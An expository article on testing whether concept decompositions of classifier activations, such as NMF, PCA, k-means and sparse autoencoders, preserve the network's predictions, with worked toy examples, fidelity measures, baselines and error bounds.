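# Testing whether discovered concepts preserve a classifier's predictions

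## What a concept decomposition is and what the test checks

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning interpretability that describes a neural network's predictions in terms of recurring patterns in its inputs, such as a texture, an object part or a type of background. Older attribution methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for a prediction, while a concept method also describes what those pixels contain. *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that the image classifier ResNet50 labelled "shovel". A heatmap shows which part of the picture led to the error. The CRAFT method linked the error to dirt and to the ski pants of people clearing snow, two patterns that often occur in pictures of shovels.

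Early concept methods needed people to supply labelled examples of every concept they wanted to study. Later methods find concepts without these examples, by breaking the network's internal activations into a small number of components that approximately add up to the originals. Researchers can then run the network's later layers on activations rebuilt from these components. If the predictions change, the components have left out something the predictions depended on.

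### From activations to concept scores

A classifier f takes an image x and returns one score per class. Choosing a layer divides f into two parts. The encoder g turns the image into that layer's activation, a vector of p numbers, and the head h turns the activation into the class scores, or logits, which the softmax function then converts into probabilities. In symbols, f(x) = h(g(x)). The split changes nothing in the network, and most concept methods place it late, where activations respond to object parts more than to edges and colours. (Some papers swap the letters g and h.)

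Stacking the activations of n inputs gives a matrix A with n rows and p columns. Depending on the method, a row may represent a whole image or a crop. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method in which each row represents a single position in the grid of activations that a convolutional layer computes, so one image supplies many rows.

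A concept decomposition approximates this matrix by a product of two others:

A ≈ UWᵀ

The matrix W has p rows and r columns, and each column wⱼ is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space. Together the columns form the dictionary. The matrix U has n rows and r columns and holds the concept scores, where Uᵢⱼ is how strongly input i contains concept j. Row i of the product UWᵀ is the weighted sum Uᵢ₁w₁ + … + Uᵢᵣwᵣ, which is the reconstruction of input i's activation.

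In an invented example with three neurons and two concepts, the direction w₁ = (2, 0, 1) responds to saw blades and w₂ = (0, 1, 1) responds to tree trunks. The last column of the table shows the result when a method has to replace each activation with one of two cluster centres.

| Crop shows | Activation | Scores on w₁, w₂ | Weighted sum | Nearest of two centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | (4, 0, 2) | 2, 0 | (4, 0, 2) | (4, 1.5, 3.5) |
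| Trunk | (0, 3, 3) | 0, 3 | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Blade and trunk | (4, 3, 5) | 2, 3 | (4, 3, 5) | (4, 1.5, 3.5) |

Two directions rebuild all three activations exactly, because the third activation is the sum of the other two. Two cluster centres cannot, since even the best grouping replaces the first and third activations with their average. This gives a total squared error of 9, and the crop with a trunk gets the same reconstruction as the crop without one. More centres would reduce the error, but clustering needs a separate centre for every combination of concepts, while a weighted sum needs only one direction per concept.

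### Four constraints on one approximation

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main concept-discovery methods all minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of A and UWᵀ. The methods differ in which matrices U and W they allow. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise states that unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints".

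K-means clustering imposes the tightest constraint, since each row of U must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts this way. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It then resizes each segment to the network's input size and computes its activation. K-means groups the segments, and ACE discards those far from their cluster's centre. Each remaining cluster is a concept. Finally, ACE scores each concept's importance as the share of class images whose class score rises when their activations move towards the concept.

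ACE does not reconstruct activations, but Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a factorisation. Under this interpretation, it loses information in the segments it discards and in the distance between each remaining segment and its cluster centre. Clustering has the advantage that each centre is an average of real activations, so the reconstruction stays close to values the head has received before.

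Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept directions to be perpendicular but doesn't constrain the scores. Eckart and Young proved that no other linear method achieves a lower squared error for a given number of directions. However, PCA's scores and directions can be negative, so its reconstructions can contain negative numbers. Many networks pass their activations through ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and a layer that does this never produces negative numbers. PCA also finds directions along which the data vary, so it can miss a concept that is present to the same degree in every image of the class.

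Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires only that U and W have no negative entries. Concepts can then only add to a reconstruction and never cancel one another, which tends to produce directions that resemble parts. Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the penultimate layer of several networks, using ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF was almost as accurate as PCA, and its concepts stayed much more consistent when they refitted the methods on different subsets of the data. But all three errors are large, so the head may not make the same predictions from the rebuilt activations as from the originals.

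A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the scores with a small network, typically one linear layer and a nonlinearity, and allows only a few nonzero scores per input. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of directions, but the dictionary can be far larger than in NMF. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than variants of NMF with the same number of active concepts. However, the SAEs were less stable. When one common type was retrained from a different random seed, the best-matched directions in the resulting dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions.

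### How CRAFT builds its dictionary

CRAFT is a good method to follow in detail, since its steps are simple and later work builds on its notation.

A concept decomposition begins with a class and collects the images that the network assigns to that class, whatever their true label. Fel and colleagues stress in the CRAFT paper that the aim is to understand the model, and that using only correctly classified images would hide its biases and failures. For example, if the network classifies a photo of an astronaut as a shovel, the photo belongs in the shovel set.

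CRAFT then takes random crops of these images and resizes each to the full input size. ACE's segments have irregular outlines, so the space around them has to be filled, and the filling can affect the activations. Rectangular crops avoid this problem, and many networks were already trained on crops. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the encoder's activations over all positions to get one vector per crop. These vectors are the rows of A = g(X), where X is the set of crops. Their entries must be non-negative, which is true for any network that applies ReLU at the chosen layer.

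The factorisation solves

min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

with the number of concepts r much smaller than n and p. Finding the best pair of matrices is computationally intractable in general. With one matrix fixed, however, finding the other is an ordinary least-squares problem with a non-negativity condition, so the solver alternates between the two until it reaches a local minimum.

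At this point a concept is a column of p numbers, which a reader can't interpret directly. CRAFT therefore illustrates each concept with the crops that score highest in the corresponding column of U. For the class "chain saw", the authors interpreted these crops as showing the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. People name the concepts by looking at the crops after the factorisation has finished.

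For a new image x, CRAFT keeps the dictionary W fixed and finds the non-negative scores u that bring uWᵀ closest to g(x). It then ranks the concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when the concept scores vary.

### The question behind the substitution test

CRAFT's objective does not include the head h, and neither do the objectives of the other three methods in their standard form. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) treat this as the defect to fix, because clustering and NMF fit the activations without regard to the predictions the head makes from them.

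The network computed its prediction from the original activation g(x), but the explanation decomposes the reconstruction uWᵀ. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the concepts' importance scores therefore describe the prediction that the head makes from the reconstruction, which may differ from the network's actual prediction. For example, an analyst could end up explaining why the network predicted "chain saw" for an input that it classified as something else.

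The substitution test looks for this directly. It replaces g(x) by the reconstruction, runs the unchanged head and compares h(uWᵀ) with h(g(x)).

Suppose the head classifies the three crops from the table into two classes, "chain saw", whose logit equals the first number of the activation, and "woodland", whose logit equals the third. On the original activations, it assigns the blade to "chain saw" (4 against 2) and the other two crops to "woodland" (3 against 0, and 5 against 4). The weighted sums leave every logit unchanged, but the cluster centres move the crop that shows both blade and trunk to "chain saw" (4 against 3.5). The top-1 agreement, the share of inputs that keep their highest-scoring class, then falls to two in three.

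### Four properties that papers run together

Papers on concept methods use "faithful" and "fidelity" to mean several different things. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that each new method they surveyed came with a new measure of faithfulness. Four properties need separate names.

Low reconstruction error means that the rebuilt activations, UWᵀ, are close to the originals, A, while prediction consistency means that the head returns nearly the same outputs for both. The toy head shows that either can occur without the other. Rebuilding the third crop, (4, 3, 5), as (4, 0, 5) gives a squared error of 9 but changes neither logit, because the second number has no weight in either of them. Rebuilding it as (4.6, 3, 4.4) gives a squared error of only 0.72 but changes the prediction from "woodland" to "chain saw". Kůr and colleagues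 distinguish prediction consistency from how well the best possible head, newly chosen for the purpose, could recover the outputs from the concept scores. The scores can retain all the necessary information even when the network's own head fails to reproduce the original outputs from the reconstruction.

A concept is intelligible if people see a common theme in its examples and agree on what it is. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this for ACE by asking about 30 participants to find the odd one out among six images. Participants answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In a second task, 56% of participants on average described a concept with the same word or a synonym of it. These are good results, but they don't show whether the reconstructions preserve the network's predictions. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable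 concepts either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that SAE training rewards only rebuilding activations from a few directions, and would reward unreadable directions just as much.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define. An explanation is usually called faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of this definition and concerns language-processing models. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a prediction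 that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but incorrect explanation of the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of prediction consistency to what they call the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to assume that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions. An explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's has therefore misdescribed the model somewhere, so a failed substitution test is evidence against the explanation. A passed test supports the explanation only to the extent that equal predictions imply equal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one the field relies on, and leave the debate over its merits to later work.

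One reason to doubt that half is that the directions (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1) also rebuild all three toy activations exactly, if the scores may be negative as they are in PCA. The crop with blade and trunk then scores 2 and 1 instead of 2 and 3. The head receives the same numbers in both cases and must return the same predictions, so no substitution test can distinguish the two decompositions. NMF rules out this alternative because the first crop would need a score of −2, but Fel and colleagues acknowledge in the CRAFT paper that non-negative factorisations are generally not unique either.

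Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that leaves out information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. These proxies can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three established measures for explanations that score or select input features, and proved that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the definition of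 faithfulness, which doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model or which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

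## Running the substitution test

A substitution test needs a trained classifier, a concept method that can rebuild activations, and two separate sets of inputs, one for fitting the dictionary and one for the comparison. The classifier's weights stay the same throughout. The test has seven steps:

1. Choose the layer that separates the encoder g from the head h.
2. Run the encoder on the training inputs and fit the dictionary W to their activations.
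3. Fix W.
4. Run the encoder on each held-out input x and compute the concept scores u of its activation.
5. Rebuild the activation as uWᵀ.
6. Run the head on g(x) and on uWᵀ.
7. Compare the two outputs.

### Layer, scores and reconstruction

For ICE, Zhang and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer. The head then averages over positions and applies one linear layer, so a concept contributes to a class score with the same weight in every image. At earlier layers the weight varies from image to image, and ICE can only estimate its average. However, the encoder has done almost all of the network's computation by the last convolutional layer, and preserved predictions don't show how it produced its activations.

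For NMF, step 4 is the non-negative least-squares problem that CRAFT solves for a new image:

min ‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², subject to u ≥ 0

With W fixed, the problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The other methods carry out steps 4 and 5 differently. PCA, for example, subtracts the mean training activation, projects the result onto its directions and adds the mean back.

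The toy dictionary from the previous section, with directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), rebuilt the three crops it came from without error, so a test on those crops would find perfect agreement. Suppose a fourth crop has the activation (5, 5, 3). Its best scores, 2 and 3, give the reconstruction (4, 3, 5). The remainder, (1, 2, −2), is perpendicular to both directions, so no other scores give a closer reconstruction. The toy head predicts "chain saw" (5 against 3) from the original activation but "woodland" (5 against 4) from the reconstruction.

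The reconstruction must also have the shape the head takes as input. ICE rebuilds the activation at every position and returns the results to the grid. CRAFT averages over positions before it factorises, so its reconstructions only fit a head that starts after the averaging. A simple way to check the code is to feed the original activations back in unchanged, which should reproduce the original outputs.

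### Four measures of the difference

Let aᵢ be the original activation of input i and âᵢ its reconstruction. The most common measure is top-1 agreement, which for n inputs is:

Top-1 agreement = (1/n) · #{i : argmax h(aᵢ) = argmax h(âᵢ)}

It registers only changes of label, and a change in confidence that leaves the label alone has no effect on it.

The relative error follows the logit s of one chosen class:

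Relative error = Σᵢ |s(aᵢ) − s(âᵢ)| / Σᵢ |s(aᵢ)|

Dividing by the size of the original scores makes the result comparable between networks. But the formula leaves out the other classes, so another class's score can overtake the chosen class's while the relative error stays at zero.

The remaining two measures compare the full probability vectors, p for the original activation and q for the reconstruction, with one entry for each class c:

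KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

L1(p, q) = Σ_c |p_c − q_c|

The KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single input can dominate the average if the reconstruction gives almost no probability to a class to which the network gave a high probability. A low average can also hide a large loss on one kind of input. The L1 distance runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that has moved between classes. It depends on absolute differences, so a class whose probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds less than 0.01 to the distance, even though it has become a hundred times less likely.

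The table applies the four measures to invented logits for "chain saw" and "woodland", with the relative error calculated for "chain saw".

| Original logits | Logits after substitution | Label kept | Relative error | KL | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 4, 3.5 | yes | 0% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 4, 1 | 6, 3 | yes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 2 | 9, 2 | yes | 25% | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| 2.02, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.02 | no | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

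In the top row, the probability of "chain saw" falls from 0.95 to 0.62. If every input in a test set changed like this, top-1 agreement would be 100% and the relative error would be zero, even though the network had gone from near certainty to a weak preference. Raising both logits by 2 gives a relative error of 50% but doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

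With logits of 12 and 2, the network is very confident. The "chain saw" logit falls by a quarter, but its probability stays above 0.999, and both probability measures remain close to zero. The bottom row is a near tie, where a tiny change flips the label. This is a complete failure under top-1 agreement, but it barely affects the other three measures.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the top row, KL(p‖q) is 0.31 and KL(q‖p) is 0.52, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it computed. Inequalities relate some of the four measures to one another and to the activation error, but none of the four can replace the others.

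### ICE and its results

This form of the test comes from ICE, and Kůr and colleagues base their own fidelity measure on it. In ICE, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much information an explanation loses. They could not measure this with ACE, because it does not reconstruct activations. Matrix factorisation does, so they call their explanations invertible.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two ResNet50 classifiers, one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one fine-tuned on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted a separate dictionary for each class on training images and evaluated it on validation or test images. The number of concepts ranged from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Across three methods (NMF, PCA and k-means), they fitted 36,000 dictionaries, which took about 1,000 hours of computing to evaluate.

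Fidelity was measured in two ways. One was top-1 agreement, with only the top five classes as candidates for the label. The other was the relative error of the true class's logit, averaged over all classes.

PCA was the most consistent method on both measures. NMF came close, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF can't use negative numbers and has no separate mean to start from. It also has to find a new set of directions whenever the number of concepts increases, while PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another. Clustering was the least consistent. In general, adding concepts made the predictions more consistent.

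Since the agreement was never complete, Zhang and colleagues accept that some explanations will be incorrect. For uses where this matters, they suggest deploying the reconstructed model in place of the original. The explanation then describes the final step of the deployed model exactly, but accuracy drops by 2–5% for NMF and PCA with 30 or more concepts. This is reasonable if exactness matters more than the extra errors, but the encoder remains as opaque as before. With one dictionary per class, the deployed system would also need a way to choose a dictionary before the class is known.

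Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw images with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates of the same class. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
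| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA for all three classifiers. Its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF concepts are at least as interpretable as clusters. PCA, which best preserved the predictions, was therefore the hardest for people to read. Participants didn't seem to notice this difficulty. On the ImageNet ResNet50, those who saw PCA concepts gave about half as many correct answers as those who saw NMF concepts, but both groups rated their confidence at 78%.

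### Refitted heads and the completeness score

ICE leaves the head as it was. A different approach trains a new component to recover the label from the concept scores, which measures how much information the scores contain. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known version, the completeness score:

η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

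Here A_model is the accuracy of the original network, A_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone. A score of 0 means predicting from the concepts is no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means it is as accurate as the network.

To estimate A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units to map concept scores to an activation, which they pass to the original head. They keep the head because the score then still depends on the model under study, and because training only the small network takes less compute.

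The score is designed to show when a set of concepts is missing something essential. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its m binary concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so m − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0 and all m have a completeness of 1.

Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%, given that guessing would score 50%. Yeh and colleagues also built a dataset of coloured shapes in which only 5 of the 15 shapes determined the labels. Participants identified all five from the concepts the team's method found, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA and 3.0 for ACE. The participants' success is better evidence than a high completeness score, because the method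 trains its concepts to maximise completeness.

A trained decoder can succeed where the original head fails because it only has to produce an activation that the head labels correctly, which needn't match the original activation. Suppose NMF has only one concept for the three original toy crops. The best direction is about (0.82, 0.59, 1). Its third number is larger than its first, so the head predicts "woodland" for every reconstruction, including the one for the crop that shows only a blade. But the concept scores still differ: 2.6 for the blade, 2.4 for the trunk and 5.0 for the crop with both. A decoder could learn to output (4, 0, 2) for scores between 2.5 and 3, and (0, 3, 3) otherwise. The head would then label all three crops correctly, but using a rule that isn't part of the original classifier.

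The same gap can appear in real networks. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) compared ICE with a decision tree trained to predict the network's labels from the same kind of NMF concept scores. The experiments used 4 to 14 bird species from CUB and 5 to 30 concepts. With 5 concepts, ICE's agreement with the network sometimes fell to 20% or less, while the tree's stayed above 50%. The scores evidently contained information that the frozen head could not use after reconstruction. Averaged over all settings, however, ICE agreed with the network on 88.9% of images and the tree on 78.7%, so training a new classifier does not guarantee a better match.

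Kůr and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They fitted five concept methods to a ResNet-50 on half of a 25,000-image ImageNet sample and measured the errors on the other half. Newly fitted heads reduced the error in the logits by at most about 9%, so the frozen head was close to the best they could find. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a small change in logits can flip many labels when the top classes have similar logits.

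Refitting becomes less informative as the number of concepts grows. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original activations, it can very probably also separate them using the scores of randomly chosen concepts, once the number of concepts is on the order of the activation's dimension. That dimension is about 2,000 for the last layer of ResNet50. With that many concepts, a refitted head could be perfectly accurate even if the concepts have nothing to do with the data.

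The completeness score is also a weak measure of prediction consistency because it compares predictions with the true labels. If a two-class network and its concept-based version are each 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs, the completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of inputs. A decoder that corrected some of the network's mistakes could push the score above 1. Training the decoder on the network's own predictions, as Mutahar and Miller did with their tree, avoids this problem. Even then, only running the reconstruction through the frozen head tests what this network does with it.

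### Choices that make a pass easy

Some choices can raise the result without improving the explanation. The most obvious is to evaluate on the training inputs, because the dictionary is fitted to minimise the error on those activations. The fourth toy crop shows how an error can appear on a new input. Zhang and colleagues and Kůr and colleagues both evaluate on held-out images.

Testing only correctly classified inputs can overstate how well the concepts preserve predictions. A network tends to be more confident when it is right, and a larger margin between the top two classes means that a larger error can leave the label unchanged. For ICE's ImageNet classifier, this restriction would also exclude the 24% of images that the network gets wrong, which are often the ones people most want explained.

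The number of candidate classes matters too. With five candidates, a random guess agrees with the network one time in five, compared with one time in a thousand for all of ImageNet. The test also misses any reconstruction that moves a class outside those five to the top. Mutahar and Miller used a bird classifier that is about 84% accurate on all 200 species but averaged 97.75% on their subsets of 4 to 14. Even within that range, ICE with 5 concepts lost more agreement as they added species.

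Averages over classes can hide complete failures. A mean agreement of 95% over 1,000 classes could come from perfect agreement on 950 and none on the other 50. Reporting the worst classes alongside the mean, or a histogram of agreement by class, would reveal such failures.

### Baselines

High agreement means little unless we know how much agreement a trivial reconstruction would achieve. The simplest baseline replaces every activation with the mean training activation, so it uses no concepts.

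This baseline can score very well when the test covers one class at a time. Suppose the head is linear and, as in CRAFT, the network assigns every input to the same class. That class has the highest logit on every input. A linear head's output for the mean activation is the mean of its outputs, so the same class also has the highest logit for the mean activation. Replacing every activation by the mean therefore gives a top-1 agreement of 100%. The KL divergence would usually reveal the problem, because every input now receives the same probabilities.

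ICE also fits one dictionary per class. Its ImageNet classifier assigns about 76% of images to their true class, so replacing each image's activations with the class mean would probably preserve the prediction for about that share of a class's images, and for more of them with only five candidate classes. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and PCA but not with the mean, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the concepts.

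One remedy is to rescale agreement the way the completeness score rescales accuracy. If the mean activation gives 90% agreement and the concepts give 95%, the concepts have recovered half of the missing 10 percentage points.

PCA with the same number of directions is a harder baseline. Comparing it with NMF shows how much the non-negativity constraint reduces consistency. Since PCA also stores a mean, a strict comparison gives it one direction fewer. A method that takes the head into account, as FACE does, can be more consistent than PCA. Yeh and colleagues proved that PCA maximises a squared-error version of completeness only under conditions they call "extremely stringent", one of which is that the head preserves distances between activations. But if PCA passes the test as easily as the method under study, the pass is no reason to prefer that method's directions.

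The third baseline uses random directions and computes the scores in the usual way. It is easy to beat when the dictionary is small, because r random directions in a space of p dimensions capture on average r/p of an activation's squared length. For 50 directions in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions, that is 2.4%. Drawing the random directions with the same covariance as the activations makes this baseline harder to beat.

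Large dictionaries are different. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with versions in which part of the autoencoder was fixed at random values or restricted to stay near them. In the main experiment, the autoencoders had 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers. In one version the directions never changed during training, in another they had to stay close to their random starting points, and in a third the encoder's weights were random.

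These baselines reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained autoencoders, on a scale where replacing every activation with the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They also came close on an automated measure of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). The baselines were only partly random, since training still adjusted their remaining parts. Explained variance also measures how well the activations are reconstructed, not whether the predictions are preserved. But the small gap suggests that a large dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having learned meaningful directions.

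Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence in artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When every direction was equally common, one popular type of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another type, which allows the same number of active concepts for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. In the more realistic case where some directions were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions.

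## Working out how far an activation error can move the output

In the toy crops, a large activation error left the output unchanged while a smaller one changed the label. A simpler example lets us calculate how far an error can move the output. Suppose a head computes logits 2a₁ and 2a₂ for two classes and does not use the third channel of the activation. The original activation is (1, 0.5, 3), and the table compares two reconstructions of it.

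| Activation | Squared error | Logits | Probabilities | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 0.5, 3) | 0 | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0 |
| Rebuilt as (1, 0.5, 2) | 1.00 | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0 |
| Rebuilt as (0.7, 0.8, 3) | 0.18 | 1.4, 1.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.16 |

The reconstruction with the smaller squared error is the worse of the two. Squared error can still bound how far the output moves, and the bound depends on the head.

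### A chain of three errors

Kůr and colleagues proved such a limit. Let a be the original activation of an input, u its concept scores and â its reconstruction. With E standing for the average over inputs, they define three root mean squared errors:

Reconstruction error: RE = √E‖a − â‖²

Fidelity error: FE = √E‖h(a) − h(â)‖²

Model completeness error: MCE = inf_η √E‖h(a) − η(u)‖²

The fidelity error measures the same thing as the substitution test, using the distance between outputs, which here are logits. In the completeness error, η can be any function from concept scores to outputs, and "inf" denotes the lowest error these functions can approach. The completeness error therefore measures how much information about the outputs is missing from the scores. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, it compares η's outputs with the network's outputs, not the true labels.

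The three errors always come in the same order:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number for which ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ holds for every pair of activations a and b, so the head stretches the distance between them by at most a factor of L. For a linear head, L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W_h, which is 2 in the example.

For every input, the definition of L gives ‖h(a) − h(â)‖ ≤ L‖a − â‖. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L · RE. The completeness error MCE is the error of the best function η. One possible η rebuilds the activation from u and runs the original head, which gives error FE, so MCE ≤ FE.

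A second input illustrates all three errors. Suppose its activation is (0.5, 1, 3), so its logits are 1 and 2, but it has the same concept scores as the first input. Both inputs then have the same reconstruction, say (0.7, 0.8, 3). The reconstruction error is 0.36, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.72, which is also the fidelity error. Any function of the scores gives both inputs the same output, so the error is smallest when that output is their average logits, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives a completeness error of 0.71.

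If the shared reconstruction were the average of the two activations, as in clustering, the original head would already return the average of their logits. Kůr and colleagues found this in practice when they ran k-means just before ResNet-50's final layer and no newly fitted head improved on the original.

When the reconstruction is exact, all three errors are zero, whatever the value of L. For inexact reconstructions, the limit is only as tight as the estimate of L. A head with several layers has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its layers' constants, but this product can be far above the true value. Three layers with a constant of 4 each give a product of 64, but the head's constant reaches 64 only if the output each layer stretches most lies along the direction the next layer stretches most. Kůr and colleagues tested only linear heads, for which they could calculate L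 exactly.

### How close real errors come to the limit

The chain would be most useful if real errors came close to the limit. Kůr and colleagues measured how close they came in the ResNet-50 experiment described earlier, using PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. Each method found 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was between 25% and 27% of L · RE. After the last residual stage, where the activations still form a grid of 49 positions, it was between 9% and 11%.

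The main reason is that L is set by the direction in which the head stretches an error most, while real errors spread over many directions. In the example, the head doubles the error (−0.3, 0.3, 0), which therefore reaches the limit, while the error (0, 0, −1) has no effect on the output. Real errors reached about 26% of the maximum. On the grid, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when the head averaged over them.

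The limit was therefore four to ten times too high, but within a given layer the factor was almost the same for every method and number of concepts. On this network, a method with a clearly lower reconstruction error also had a lower average error in its logits. This link is stronger than the three-channel example suggests, and it supports using reconstruction error as a rough guide when comparing methods on one layer.

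This evidence is limited to a single network, and the errors are averages over thousands of images, so individual images can behave like the two reconstructions in the table. The pattern may not hold for other models, since some sparse autoencoders leave errors that harm a model's outputs more than random errors of the same size. The logit errors were also large, at about 6 for the predicted class in the four methods with linear decoders. If a logit falls by 6 while the others stay the same, the odds of that class shrink by a factor of about 400.

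### Whether reconstruction error controls predictions

Bhusal and colleagues, arguing for adding a KL term to NMF, take the stricter view that low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". They consider a linear head with weights W_h, where an activation error δ = â − a changes the logits by W_hδ. A fixed gain α multiplies the logits before softmax. If the weights or the gain are large, even a tiny δ can change the probabilities substantially.

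This shows that no single level of reconstruction error is safe for every network. But a trained classifier has one head, with fixed weights and gain, and for that head the reconstruction error limits the KL divergence.

The following derivation is in neither paper. It only needs the definition of softmax and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random variables with a limited range. Let Δ = W_hδ be the vector of logit changes, and include any gain in W_h. If z is the vector of original logits, then p = softmax(z) and q = softmax(z + Δ). Taking the logarithm of their ratio for class c gives

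ln(p_c / q_c) = ln E_p[exp Δ] − Δ_c

Here E_p is the average over classes, with each class weighted by its original probability. Multiplying by p_c and adding up over the classes gives an exact formula:

KL(p‖q) = ln E_p[exp Δ] − E_p[Δ]

In the example, the second reconstruction changes the logits by −0.6 and 0.6. The formula gives −0.115 + 0.277 = 0.162, which matches the table.

Hoeffding's lemma states that if a random variable X always lies in an interval of width R, then ln E[exp X] − E[X] is at most R²/8. Here, X is the logit change of a class drawn at random according to p, and R is the gap between the largest and smallest changes. For any two entries of Δ, the square of their difference is at most twice the sum of their squares, so R² ≤ 2‖Δ‖². Therefore:

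KL(p‖q) ≤ R²/8 ≤ ‖W_hδ‖²/4 ≤ L²‖δ‖²/4

For the reconstruction that changes the label, every limit in this line equals 0.18, just above the true value of 0.162. For the harmless reconstruction, ‖W_hδ‖²/4 is 0, but L²‖δ‖²/4 is 1, because L does not depend on the error's direction.

The same constant follows from *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025), which proved that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their logits. Many earlier papers had assumed only that it is no greater than the distance between the logits. KL(p‖q) is the gap between ln Σ exp(z_c) and its tangent at the original logits. Softmax is the gradient of this function, so Nair's bound keeps the gap to at most ‖Δ‖²/4. The bound also extends the chain to probabilities, whose root mean squared error is at most (L/2) · RE.

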